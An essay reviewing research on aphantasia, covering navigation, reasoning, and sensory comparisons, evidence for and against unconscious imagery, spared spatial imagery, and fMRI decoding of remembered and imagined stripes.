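Poor visual memory is one possible explanation. A player who can't remember what a bend in the river looked like may not recognize it on returning. Another possibility is that people with aphantasia learn less from the map. The time players spent looking at the map was not significantly related to any other measure, so there is no sign that slower players rushed this step. But two people can study a map for the same length of time and learn different amounts.

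The delay could also come from having more to remember, whatever form the memory takes. Someone who turns the map into a list of instructions ("left, second right, straight on") will cope with a short route but struggle with a long one. Li and colleagues doubt that verbal methods are enough for the harder levels. According to Aphantasia Network's *spatial imagery* page, the researchers suggest that picturing a map helps most when there is a lot to remember. This would also fit the results of Pounder and colleagues' ball-moving puzzles, where people with aphantasia fell further behind as solutions required more moves.

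A player can finish late either by taking a wrong turning or by hesitating at junctions along the right route. The length of the route can distinguish the two. Li and colleagues measured it, but their abstract reports a group difference only in time. On other tasks, people with aphantasia are often slow without making more mistakes, so they may have hesitated here rather than got lost.

A smaller piece of evidence suggests that people with aphantasia have more trouble with the details of a place than with its general layout. In *Impoverished recall of sensory details along infrequently travelled routes in aphantasia* (2025), 65 people with aphantasia and 72 without it described routes they knew from everyday life. As the title indicates, those with aphantasia recalled less sensory detail about routes they seldom took.

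*When the Inner Eye Fails* (Faromika, 2025) describes SD, a woman with aphantasia. Her navigation was intact on tests that included Sea Hero Quest, but she had difficulty with tasks that required fine spatial detail. SD also has prosopagnosia, a difficulty in recognising faces. The brain regions for recognising faces and landmarks lie close together and sometimes overlap, so her difficulty with spatial detail may not come from aphantasia.

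In *Spatial Navigation and Representations of Spatial Information in Visual Aphantasia*, Cronin and Weisberg (2026) say that research has neglected navigation without imagery, and they propose to test it on a virtual campus.

### When pictures get in the way

A mental picture may hinder people in some tasks. *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis* (Knauff and Johnson-Laird, 2003) summarises experiments the pair first published in 2002, in which people solved short logic puzzles. In one, participants learned that a dog was cleaner than a cat and that an ape was dirtier than the cat, and had to decide whether the dog must be cleaner than the ape.

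The answer is yes, and it would still be yes if "smarter" and "dumber" replaced "cleaner" and "dirtier". Knauff and Johnson-Laird kept the animals and the logic the same and changed only the relation. They had first asked other people to rate how easily each relation brought to mind a visual image or a spatial layout, then used the ratings to choose four kinds of relation.

| Kind of relation | Example | Average time for correct answers |
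|---|---|---|
| Easy to arrange in space, hard to picture | ancestor of, further north | 3.5 seconds |
| Easy to picture and to arrange in space | above, in front of | 3.7 seconds |
| Hard to picture or to arrange in space | better, smarter | 3.8 seconds |
| Easy to picture, hard to arrange in space | cleaner, fatter | 4.5 seconds |

The 24 participants were significantly slower on the last kind, but their response times on the other three did not differ reliably. Accuracy was similar across all four kinds. Researchers now call this slowdown the visual imagery impedance effect.

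"Above" is also easy to picture, but it does not slow people down. Knauff and Johnson-Laird argue that this is because people reason with mental models, which are simplified representations of how things are related. If A is above B and B is above C, a column with A at the top and C at the bottom is enough to show that A is above C, and a picture of the column would show the same order. But a picture of a dirty hat and a slightly cleaner cup includes the stains, the brim and the handle, none of which help. The reasoner has to hold these details in mind and then find the relevant part.

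Knauff and Johnson-Laird also scanned the brains of 12 men as they listened to the puzzles. Only relations like "cleaner" produced extra activity in an early visual area at the back of the brain, which suggests that these puzzles brought pictures to mind. However, the men were not significantly slower on them (2.1 seconds against 2.0). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the pictures caused the delay, and "cleaner" may be harder to reason about for some other reason.

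If mental pictures cause the delay, people who have none should not show it. Damien Le Clézio, Maël Delem and colleagues tested this in *The impact of mental images on reasoning* (2026). According to Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026), the participants were 104 French speakers: 57 typical imagers, 30 people with no visual imagery and 17 with faint imagery. Each solved 27 puzzles about the letters A to D. Nine puzzles used relations that are easy to picture, nine used spatial relations and nine used relations that are hard to picture.

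Relations that are easy to picture slowed typical imagers by about 2.4 seconds, which confirms the original effect. They slowed people with aphantasia by about 1.7 seconds overall. Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way*, an article based on a discussion with Le Clézio and Delem, reports that within the aphantasia group the delay was 2.2 seconds for people with faint imagery and 1.3 seconds for those with none.

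These averages fall in the order that the theory predicts, but they don't establish that the effect fades as imagery does. The delay in people with no imagery was uncertain, and the study did not show that it was absent or smaller than in typical imagers. The article's claim that the effect "largely disappeared" in this group therefore goes further than the study's results.

To illustrate with invented margins of error, suppose the delay was 2.4 ± 1.2 seconds in typical imagers and 1.3 ± 1.6 seconds in people with no imagery. The first is clearly above zero and the second is not. But the margin for the difference between them combines both uncertainties:

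2.4 − 1.3 = 1.1 seconds, with a margin of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 seconds

The true difference could then be anything from 3.1 seconds in the predicted direction to 0.9 seconds in the opposite direction. The real study had only 30 people with no imagery, who each solved nine puzzles of each kind online, at their own pace.

Le Clézio and colleagues have described the result differently in different abstracts. In the abstract of their preprint, *The Impact of Mental Images on Reasoning*, they called the difference between the groups inconclusive, and in the published abstract they wrote that the effect "may be smaller" in aphantasia. In their conference abstract, *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?* (2026), they wrote without qualification that it was smaller. The more cautious versions are right. If further evidence confirms a delay of more than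 a second in people with no imagery, mental images cannot be its only cause, unless these people form images unconsciously.

Even a clear difference would show only that words like "cleaner" in a puzzle slow people with aphantasia less than other people, not that people with aphantasia reason better in general. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

### Comparing absent things

Some questions about appearance don't require people to remember a particular scene, such as those in the comparison task in *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*. Suggate, Milton and Tree asked 22 questions about brightness or colour, 27 about loudness and 19 about touch, such as which of two things is softer or stickier. Their participants included 48 people with aphantasia and 95 without it.

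People with aphantasia answered 96% of questions correctly, and other participants 93%. The difference was largest for touch (95.6% against 90.0%), smaller for vision (97.3% against 94.5%), and not significant for sound. Both groups scored close to the maximum, so harder questions might have produced a different gap.

Suggate and colleagues describe the aphantasia group as slower, but this is less certain than the difference in accuracy. The group's average response time was 1.85 seconds, compared with 1.78 for the others, and the difference was not significant when each person counted once (p = .46). It became highly significant when they treated all 9,438 responses as independent, but this exaggerates the evidence because a slow person tends to be slow on every question. Without the 16 people whose response times varied most, the difference came closer to significance (p = .08).

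Suggate and colleagues calculated the balanced integration score, their correction for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, as follows:

score = z(accuracy) − z(response time)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A person who gains one standard deviation in accuracy by becoming one standard deviation slower keeps the same score. On this measure, the groups did not differ overall (p = .61). The remaining advantage on touch was small (p = .044) and would not be significant after correcting for testing three senses. The researchers also had not planned the analysis.

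The correction may also have removed too much. The aphantasia group was more accurate by 0.78 between-person standard deviations and slower by only 0.13. Applying the formula to each person's averages would probably have put the group ahead. Recruitment may explain some of that lead. The people with aphantasia came from a database of volunteers for imagery research and may have been more motivated than the others, who were students or members of an online panel. More of them also had postgraduate degrees (40% against 18%), although education did not predict performance.

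Overall, the results give no sign that people with aphantasia are worse at these comparisons, and only weak evidence that they are better. They do seem to approach them differently. When asked how they had found the answers, 49% of people with aphantasia described reasoning from facts and 16% described imagery, compared with 8% and 71% of the other participants.

### Appearance, layout and both together

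People with aphantasia generally do well on tasks that require only layout, such as mental rotation, spatial span and placing objects correctly in a drawing. How well they do on tasks about appearance depends partly on whether they already know the answer or have to recover it from something they saw briefly. For example, someone can know that chocolate is browner than butter without picturing either, but is unlikely to already know the pattern on an unfamiliar chair.

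In their review, Jin and colleagues found that people with aphantasia do as well as others on simple working memory tests, but worse on tests that require remembering small visual differences. Phillips describes an experiment by Monzel and Reuter in which people with aphantasia were slower to find hidden objects in crowded scenes, as in a "Where's Wally?" book. Picturing the object probably helps other people spot it.

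Drawing a whole room and navigating a complicated route both involve appearance and layout. In drawing, researchers can partly separate the two by scoring colour and position independently. But the number of objects a person draws doesn't measure visual memory alone, because people can remember the objects as a list of words and may forget some if the list gets too long.

Nobody has yet separated the effects of appearance, layout and memory load on performance in Sea Hero Quest. Researchers could change only the scenery while keeping the map and route the same. If people with aphantasia fell behind when the landmarks were hard to put into words, but not when each had an obvious name, visual memory would be the likely cause. If they fell behind equally in both versions, and more so as the route got longer, the cause would more likely be the amount they had to remember.

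## What explains good performance without reported images?

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main explanations. People with aphantasia may have ordinary images but describe them differently, or fail to notice them. They may have images that never become conscious. They may have no images and use words or rules instead. Or they may lack only object imagery and solve spatial problems with spatial imagery.

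| Explanation | Images present | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual reporting or faulty introspection | Ordinary images | Imagining affects perception and the body as it does in other people |
| Unconscious imagery | Images without experience | Images still influence behaviour, at least when nobody asks for them |
| Verbal or analytic strategies | None | Performance drops when people can't use words or rules |
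| Spared spatial imagery | Spatial images only | Layout tasks go well, but imagined colour and brightness have no effect |

Spared spatial imagery fits the evidence best overall. It probably doesn't explain everyone's performance, because some people with aphantasia seem to rely mainly on words.

### Do people misdescribe ordinary images?

Nobody can compare their own mental images with someone else's. In a 1981 critique of the VVIQ quoted by Phillips, Kaufmann pointed out that people with similar experiences may rate them very differently because they have no objective standard. One person might choose "vague and dim" for an experience that another would rate as "no image at all". Even the minimum score of 16 doesn't guarantee that someone never has images. In a survey by Zeman and colleagues, 30% of people with that score said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery.

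Many people with aphantasia can compare their lack of visual imagery with the imagery they have in other senses. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, says he can imagine sounds reasonably vividly and notices nothing similar for sights. He cites an analysis in which about 30% of people with aphantasia lacked only visual imagery. If these people were only using the rating scale in an unusual way, they would have to be doing so for sight but not for hearing or touch.

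The idea that people with aphantasia have images but fail to notice them has a similar problem. It is unclear why they would miss deliberate visual images but notice imagined sounds, or the visual dreams that many of them report. The comparison with other senses is less useful for the roughly 24% in the same analysis who reported no imagery in any sense.

### Testing for images without relying on descriptions

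If people with aphantasia had ordinary mental images but didn't report them, imagining something should still affect their perception and their bodies in the usual way. Researchers have looked for three such effects.

#### Binocular rivalry

When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one for a while and then the other, rather than a blend. Imagining one picture beforehand makes typical imagers more likely to see that one first.

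Keogh and Pearson used this effect to test people with aphantasia in 2018. Participants imagined either a red patch with horizontal stripes or a green patch with vertical stripes, then saw both patches at once, one in each eye. Typical imagers tended to see the patch they had imagined. In people with aphantasia, imagining a patch made no difference to which one they saw.

#### Pupil size

Pupils shrink in bright light, and also shrink a little when people imagine something bright. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022) showed participants one or four triangles, either bright or dark, for five seconds. After an eight-second gap to let any after-image fade, participants imagined the triangles while looking at a plain grey screen. The screen was equally bright on every trial, so it could not cause a difference in pupil size.

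The 42 people in the general sample had larger pupils when they imagined dark triangles than when they imagined bright ones. The 18 people with aphantasia showed no significant difference (p = .67), although their pupils responded normally to real triangles. Their pupils were larger when they tried to imagine four triangles than just one. Mental effort widens the pupils, so this suggests they were trying to do the task.

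The evidence that the pupil effect is absent in aphantasia is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 3.2 in favour of no effect. Kay and colleagues had also confirmed participants' aphantasia partly by checking that imagining had little effect on what they saw in a rivalry test. In the general sample, people with weak rivalry effects also tended to have weak pupil effects (the correlation was 0.62 for single triangles). Selecting people with weak rivalry effects would therefore tend to select people with weak pupil effects, so the pupil result is not fully independent confirmation of the rivalry result.

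#### Skin conductance

Fear makes people sweat slightly, which helps their skin conduct electricity. Wicken and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance while people read frightening stories. It rose in typical imagers but barely changed in people with aphantasia. Frightening pictures did raise it in people with aphantasia, so their bodies could react to fear normally. Wicken and colleagues also excluded trials on which participants could not summarise the story afterwards, which makes careless reading an unlikely explanation.

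Therapists sometimes weaken a fear by asking people to imagine the thing they are afraid of. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) compared people with and without aphantasia and concluded that thinking about the feared thing, without picturing it, is enough to weaken the fear. A flat response to a story is therefore a less direct sign of missing images than a failure to respond to imagined light.

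Together, the three tests are strong evidence against the idea that people with aphantasia have ordinary images but describe them oddly, since an unusual understanding of the word "vivid" would not change the size of someone's pupils.

### Could the images be unconscious?

The philosopher Bence Nanay has proposed that people with aphantasia have mental images but don't experience them. Michel, Morales, Block and Lau make a similar proposal, comparing aphantasia to blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in some or all of their field of view. But when asked to guess what is there, they often do much better than chance. In the same way, someone with aphantasia might mentally rotate an object using an image they aren't aware of.

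The best behavioural support comes from people who do well without knowing how. *Visual working memory performance in aphantasia* describes a woman who performed normally on a task designed to require imagery, but had little insight into how well she was doing. In Liu and Bartolomeo's experiment, people with aphantasia were about as accurate as typical imagers when comparing things that were not in front of them, but less confident.

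Neither result shows that an image was present. Most of Liu and Bartolomeo's questions were about length, roundness, height or position, and people could answer them with spatial imagery. The colour questions were about which of two foods was darker or lighter, and people could answer those from general knowledge.

#### Why do unconscious images have so little effect?

If unconscious images are good enough to solve rotation problems, we might expect them to influence rivalry and pupil size too. Nanay replies that voluntary imagery does not influence rivalry in people with aphantasia. Phillips objects that it does in other people, and that Nanay gives no independent reason why people with aphantasia should differ.

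Michel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may not have followed the instructions, or may not have bothered to use imagery when the task didn't require it. But the pupil results suggest they were making an effort, and participants in the fear study didn't have to form images deliberately, because stories normally bring images to mind. Phillips also points out that Michel and colleagues think people with aphantasia do form images in other experiments, where they have no greater incentive to do so.

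A better defence is that these tests may detect only conscious images. *New Light on the Mind's Eye* describes how, when one eye sees a bright picture and the other a dark one, the pupils shrink as the bright picture takes over in the person's awareness, even though the light reaching the eyes has not changed. If imagined light works the same way, an unconscious bright image might have no effect on the pupils. The pupil test is therefore much better evidence against ordinary conscious images than against unconscious ones.

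#### An implicit test

Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, tested for mental images without asking participants to form any. Their online experiment had 151 participants, 89 with aphantasia and 62 with typical imagery. In the first part, red patches always had horizontal stripes and blue patches always had vertical stripes. Participants saw each type of patch 50 times and pressed a key to indicate its colour.

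In the second part, a plain red or blue circle appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a striped patch. Participants now had to say whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. If a red circle automatically brings back an image of the red patch, people should respond faster to horizontal stripes after a red circle than after a blue one. Half of the patches were black, so that participants could not simply match colours.

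Typical imagers were about 30 milliseconds faster when the circle and the stripes belonged together. People with aphantasia were about 2 milliseconds faster, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = .73). In a second task, participants deliberately imagined the red or blue patch before seeing the stripes. The advantage was again about 30 milliseconds for typical imagers and about 5 for people with aphantasia.

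Purkart and colleagues also separated people with the minimum VVIQ score of 16 from those with faint imagery, who scored between 17 and 32. For the 46 people with the minimum score, the results of the implicit task were about 13 times as likely if the circle had no effect as if it had one. The 37 people with faint imagery were about 10 milliseconds faster, but this difference was not clearly different from zero. They may have some unconscious imagery, or the group may include a few people whose imagery is close to normal.

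The study is the most direct evidence against unconscious images, but it depends on the assumption that images caused the effect in typical imagers. Typical imagers could instead have learned a simple association between red and horizontal. Using black patches doesn't rule this out, because the association would help equally with black and red stripes. The first part of the experiment required participants to identify only the colour, so those with aphantasia may have paid less attention to the direction of the stripes. If the implicit and explicit tasks both measure the same ability to form images, people who showed a large effect in the implicit task would also be expected to show one in the explicit task, but they did not tend to.

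Phillips questions the comparison between aphantasia and blindsight. He thinks people with blindsight may have degraded conscious vision that they are too cautious to report. If so, people with aphantasia could have some conscious imagery that they don't mention because it is so unlike ordinary seeing.

### Do people use words and rules instead?

Many people with aphantasia say they use words or rules, and in some tasks their performance supports this. For example, Zeman and colleagues asked MX, the surveyor who lost his imagery after a heart procedure, to remember positions in a grid. Most people do worse on this task if they have to tap out a pattern at the same time, but are less affected by repeating the word "the". Repeating the word disrupted MX more than tapping did, as would be expected if he was storing the positions in words.

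#### Remembering the angle of a line

Memory for orientation is a more detailed test. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction* links this advantage to the early visual cortex, which is more finely tuned to vertical and horizontal lines. People who remember a line by keeping an image of it should therefore show the same advantage.

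Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021), in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia could hold as much visual, spatial and numerical information in mind as other people. But they did not remember vertical and horizontal lines significantly better than slanted ones, and they were less likely to say they had kept the pattern in mind as an image. Keogh and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia used a different strategy. They could, for instance, have remembered a line as "two o'clock" or "60 degrees". The patterns stayed on the screen for at least a second, which gave them time to think of a label.

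The missing advantage for vertical and horizontal lines is better evidence against the use of a visual image than for the use of verbal labels. "Vertical" and "horizontal" are easy labels to remember, so people who rely on words might also do better with those lines. The lack of a significant effect in the aphantasia group also does not by itself show that the two groups differ.

Earlier work also suggests that people with weak imagery remember patterns differently. In *Mental Imagery and Visual Working Memory*, a bright background interfered with visual memory in people with strong imagery but not in people with weak imagery. The light presumably disrupted mental images that people with weak imagery were not using.

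#### Trying to prevent verbal labels

In *Memory without Imagery*, Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022) designed a test to make labels harder to use. A striped patch appeared for a quarter of a second, followed immediately by a patch of random noise to remove any lingering trace of it. Nine seconds later, participants turned a wheel to match the angle of the stripes. On half the trials, they had to remember the positions of four dots during the delay.

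Knight and colleagues expected the 20 people with aphantasia, who all had the minimum VVIQ score, to do worse than typical imagers. They found no significant difference between the groups (p = .39), with or without the dots. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 2.5, which is weak evidence. The comparison group was also small, because the researchers excluded five of its 22 members, who appeared to be answering at random.

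Phillips treats this study as strong evidence against verbal strategies, since the task was meant to prevent them. Knight and colleagues are less sure that the task succeeded, and think people with aphantasia most likely still used some non-visual method. Because the study ran online, they could not have participants repeat a word aloud to keep them from naming the angle.

A label would also have been precise enough. Someone could remember the angle of the stripes as the nearest hour on a clock face. The hours are 30° apart, so the label would be wrong by at most 15°, and by 7.5° on average. Participants' average error was about 13° on trials without the dots. A person using only clock times could therefore do as well as the average participant, provided they could choose the right hour after such a brief look.

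Phillips describes an experiment by Reeder and colleagues in which people compared the angles of two striped patterns shown four seconds apart. People with aphantasia mostly said they had remembered where on the screen a stripe ended, or imagined tracing the stripe with a finger or their eyes. These methods use neither words nor a picture of the pattern, and Phillips counts them as spatial imagery.

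Later work has not settled the question. In *Aphantasia and visual working memory* (2026), Knight, Milton and Zeman again found no direct evidence of a memory impairment, either in people's answers or in what a decoder could read from their brain activity. However, the preprint *Mental Imagery abilities affect visual working memory performance* reports that imagery does make a difference.

### Spared spatial imagery

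In 2019 Blazhenkova and Pechenkova proposed that most people diagnosed with aphantasia have lost object imagery but kept spatial imagery. Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, argues that this accounts for both the good performance and the missing bodily responses. People who can't imagine brightness have no bright image to make their pupils shrink, and the rivalry test depends on imagining red or green. But they don't need colour or brightness to rotate a block object or remember a sequence of positions.

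The explanation also fits people's low VVIQ scores, since someone who imagines only where things are may reasonably answer "no image at all".

#### Patients who lost one kind of imagery

In 1985 Levine and colleagues described two patients with brain damage. One had excellent spatial imagery but trouble imagining colours, faces and animals. The other could imagine how things looked but had severe difficulty with spatial imagery.

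In 1988 Farah and colleagues described another patient with the first pattern. This patient performed normally on mental rotation, scanning an imagined map and remembering positions in a grid, but very badly on questions about the colours of things, their relative sizes and the tails of animals.

Researchers have found patients who can imagine layouts but not appearances, and also the reverse. The reverse pattern makes it unlikely that damage affects object imagery first simply because questions about appearance are harder. The evidence shows that the two kinds of imagery can be impaired separately, but not that this has happened in people with lifelong aphantasia, whose brains may have developed differently from the start.

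A survey of 434 people by Palermo and colleagues suggests that people without brain damage can also lack object imagery or spatial imagery without lacking both. According to Phillips, 3.1% of respondents reported lacking object imagery and 3.5% reported lacking spatial imagery, but only one person reported lacking both.

#### Rotation in people blind from birth

People who have been blind from birth have no visual experiences to recreate as images, yet they too take longer on rotation tasks as the angle increases. Blind participants have produced other results that psychologists once took as signs of visual imagery, such as taking longer to scan between points that are further apart in an imagined layout.

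Spatial imagery based on touch or movement is therefore enough to produce the usual results on rotation tasks. Sighted people may use it too, since brain areas involved in movement are active when they mentally rotate objects. But people with aphantasia have been able to see all their lives, and could be using a visual form of spatial imagery, or no imagery at all.

#### Do people with aphantasia report spatial imagery?

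In several studies, people with aphantasia rated their spatial imagery as highly as other people did, but rated their object imagery far lower. Phillips argues that their spatial imagery must therefore be conscious. He also cites research in which people who rated their spatial imagery highly did better at mental rotation, whereas those who rated their object imagery highly did not.

These ratings are less direct evidence of experience than they seem. The questionnaire includes the statement "I can easily imagine and mentally rotate 3-dimensional geometric figures." Someone who knows they usually get rotation problems right may agree with it, whatever they experience while solving them.

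People with aphantasia sometimes rate their spatial imagery lower than typical imagers do. Purkart and colleagues found average spatial imagery scores of 41.0 for people with aphantasia and 45.6 for typical imagers, on a scale from 15 to 75. The gap was much larger for object imagery (23.9 against 46.5). Some people with aphantasia may have slightly weaker spatial imagery, even if they have kept most of it.

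#### Problems with the explanation

The main weakness of the explanation is that Phillips uses "spatial imagery" very broadly, to include abstract representations of position, sketchy visual images, and imagined touch and movement. When a task depends on colour, he adds that people may use general knowledge. It is hard to think of a good score that couldn't be explained in one of these ways. There is also no clear line between an abstract spatial image and a spatial description that isn't an image, which matters for the proposal that the mind can simulate a scene without drawing it.

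Some results about orientation are also hard for Phillips to explain. The patches in the rivalry experiment differed in both colour and stripe direction. Phillips thinks that people with aphantasia can use spatial imagery to remember the direction of a line, so they could presumably also imagine horizontal stripes without any colour. Yet doing so did not make them more likely to see the horizontal patch. One possible answer is that abstract spatial imagery doesn't affect the early stages of vision. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the experiment with grey patches that differ only in stripe direction, to see whether typical imagers still show the effect and people with aphantasia still do not.

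Research on faces tests the prediction that people with aphantasia should have trouble with appearance. In *Individuals with aphantasia show independent impairments in face perception and face memory*, Pounder, Stantić and colleagues tested 34 people with aphantasia and 41 typical imagers. On a test of memory for unfamiliar faces, the aphantasia group averaged 50.0 out of 72 and the typical imagers 56.4.

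This fits a loss of object imagery, but the aphantasia group also did worse on a task that needed no memory. When they rated how similar two faces looked side by side, their ratings were further from those of face-recognition software. Missing imagery can't easily explain that result. About a quarter of the group reported problems with faces serious enough to suggest prosopagnosia, so a separate difficulty with faces may partly explain their lower scores.

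### Different people may use different methods

People with the same VVIQ score may think in quite different ways, although all four explanations are usually stated as if aphantasia were one condition. *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia* looked for such differences in 45 people with aphantasia and 51 typical imagers. Participants answered questionnaires about their imagery and their use of words, and took tests of reasoning and memory.

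A standard comparison of the two groups found no differences on any of the tests. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort people into clusters with similar scores, without including data on who had aphantasia. This produced three clusters.

| | People with aphantasia | Typical imagers | Typical profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal cluster | 32 | 0 | Little imagery in any sense, strong reliance on words |
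| Spatial cluster | 13 | 17 | Strong spatial imagery |
| Visual cluster | 0 | 34 | Vivid imagery in vision and other senses |

Spared spatial imagery is a natural explanation for the 13 people with aphantasia in the spatial cluster. It is less convincing for the 32 in the verbal cluster, who made up 71% of the aphantasia group. They said they relied heavily on words, and they had lower spatial imagery scores, which combined self-ratings with a test of spatial reasoning. Still, their spatial scores were no lower than those of typical imagers in the visual cluster. They may have ordinary spatial imagery but prefer words when they can use them.

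The number and size of the clusters are uncertain. About 1,200 people opened the study link, but only 96 completed the session, which usually took nearly an hour and a half. People who finish such a long session may not be typical. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory. A larger sample could produce different clusters, or show that people vary gradually between spatial and verbal methods.

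The study also asked about people's general habits rather than how they solved each problem, and someone who usually thinks in words may still use spatial imagery to rotate an object. On the tests of verbal reasoning and memory for positions, people with aphantasia in the verbal cluster did about as well as those in the spatial cluster, so scores alone would not have revealed any difference in how they think.

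## What do brain decoders find when no image is experienced?

When people with aphantasia remember something or try to imagine it, researchers can often identify it from their brain activity. Some of the information is in early visual cortex, the region at the back of the head where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Researchers disagree about whether this information amounts to a picture.

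### How a decoder reads brain activity

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 2 millimetres across, and records the signal from each. A voxel contains so many neurons that its activity alone reveals very little about what someone is looking at. But one voxel may respond slightly more to vertical stripes and another to horizontal ones, and a decoder can combine hundreds of these small differences to infer what the person is looking at.

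Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers*, used a decoder to read the angle of a striped patch that people were holding in memory. They worked in four steps:

1. They scanned each participant during 320 trials, in eight blocks of 40. The researchers knew which angle the participant had to remember on each trial.
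2. They turned the activity of early visual cortex on each trial into a list of numbers, one per voxel, using about 1,750 voxels on average.
3. They fitted the decoder to seven of the eight blocks, so that it predicted the angle from the voxels as accurately as possible.
4. They tested it on the remaining block, and repeated the process until every block had served as the test.

Two lines can differ by at most 90°, so Weber and colleagues scored the decoder as follows:

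accuracy = (90° − average error) ÷ 90°

A perfect decoder scores 100%. Random guesses are wrong by 45° on average, so chance is 50%.

Researchers probe a neural network in the same way, using latent states instead of voxels. The main difference is that they can read every number in a latent state exactly, whereas fMRI blurs together many neurons and several seconds of activity, and adds noise. A decoder that fails on brain scans is therefore weaker evidence that the information is missing than a probe that fails on a latent state.

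### Remembering an angle

In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, participants saw two striped patches, each for 0.4 seconds and each followed by flickering noise to remove any after-image. They then saw the number 1 or 2, which indicated which patch to remember. After ten seconds with only a small dot on the screen, they rotated a new patch to match the remembered angle.

During the delay, the decoder was about 12 percentage points above chance, which means its average error was about 34° instead of the 45° expected by chance. It recovered only a faint trace of the angle, and participants' own answers were much more accurate. It could decode the angle of the other patch only briefly, at the start of the trial, so the signal that lasted through the delay was related to what people were remembering and was not just left over from what they had seen.

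Weber and colleagues compared 20 people with weak imagery (average VVIQ score 40.8) with 20 people with strong imagery (average 70.7). They expected a clearer signal in the strong-imagery group but found no significant difference. The Bayes factor was 5.3 in favour of no difference over the predicted difference, which is moderate evidence.

However, most of the weak imagers did not have aphantasia, as only five scored below 32. The decoder performed above chance for these five, but such a small group can't show that the signal is as strong in aphantasia as in other people.

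The decoder also worked better on people who remembered the angles more precisely (a correlation of 0.73), among both weak and strong imagers. This is a reason to suspect that people use the information in early visual cortex to answer. But a person who concentrates well, or keeps still in the scanner, might have both a better memory and a clearer scan, so a causal intervention would be needed to confirm that people use the information.

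Weber and colleagues leave open what form the memory takes. Someone could remember an angle by attending to the places on the screen where a line at that angle would end, and attending to a location also changes activity in early visual cortex.

### Trying to imagine stripes

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested imagination instead of memory in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*. They scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 typical imagers, according to *Mind blindness decoded* (Matson, 2025), an article from one researcher's university. They had checked participants' imagery with both the VVIQ and the binocular rivalry test.

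In the scanner, a cue told participants which coloured, striped patch to imagine and whether to place it on the left or right. They then rated how vivid the image was. *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people with aphantasia gave an average rating of about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. In other scans, participants looked at the patches.

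Chang and colleagues used signals from primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of early visual cortex, to decode what people were trying to imagine. The decoding worked equally well in both groups, but the signals differed in two ways.

The first difference was where V1 responded. Each side of the brain normally processes the opposite half of what we see. When typical imagers imagined a patch on the right, V1 responded more strongly on the left side of the brain, as it would for a real patch. In people with aphantasia, it responded more strongly on the same side as the imagined patch.

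The second difference appeared in cross-decoding, in which researchers train a decoder on one condition and test it on another. In typical imagers, a decoder trained on brain activity during seeing could identify what they were imagining, and vice versa, but neither direction worked in people with aphantasia. Chang and colleagues conclude that V1 represents what these people try to imagine, but with "less or transformed sensory information".

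Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, told Matson that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. The decoder worked equally well in both groups, which fits "distorted" better than "weak".

The decoding could also reflect eye movements rather than images. Dolan notes that the researchers did not track participants' eyes in the scanner. A person who moved their eyes slightly along the imagined stripes would produce different brain activity for each pattern, and that activity would not resemble the response to a patch they were looking at. As the previous section described, some people with aphantasia say they remember a striped pattern by imagining tracing it with a finger or their eyes. Weber and colleagues did record eye movements in 26 of their participants, and found that these movements didn't account for the decoding.

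People with aphantasia may also have been thinking in words. Chang and colleagues found more activity in regions involved in language and hearing when these participants tried to imagine the patches. They may have started by describing the patches to themselves, and the description may then have affected V1 in a way that has little to do with seeing.

Participants only had to imagine the patches and rate them, so there were no right or wrong answers. The experiment therefore can't show that the information in V1 helps people with aphantasia do anything.

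### Does this count as unconscious imagery?

The results seem to support the theory that people with aphantasia have images they don't experience. In a published reply, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, argue that they do not. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, set out the three properties that the reply requires of the brain activity behind any mental image, conscious or not:

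- It occurs in the relevant sensory system, which for visual imagery is the visual system.
- It differs according to what the person is imagining, so that an apple produces a different pattern from a banana.
- It resembles the activity produced by seeing the same thing.

The activity that Chang and colleagues found in aphantasia has the first two properties but not the third. Scholz and colleagues also expect unconscious imagery to affect behaviour as conscious imagery does, so the missing effects on binocular rivalry and pupil size also count against calling this activity unconscious imagery.

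This disagreement is partly about words. In a 2026 talk, *A neural model of conscious mental imagery and aphantasia*, Liu accepts that people with aphantasia have an "unconscious visual representation" and objects only to calling it imagery. Both sides therefore agree that the visual system contains information that people don't experience as an image.

Blomkvist (2025) argues in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia* that the choice of word matters for explaining performance. If cross-decoding fails, the representation differs from perception in either content or format. Either way, it is unclear why it should help people in the way an image would. Blomkvist concludes that the question remains open.

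However, a representation doesn't have to be an image to be useful. If someone only needs to remember an angle, a code for the angle is enough. Blomkvist's argument therefore makes it harder to explain good performance with unconscious images, but not with unconscious information of another kind.

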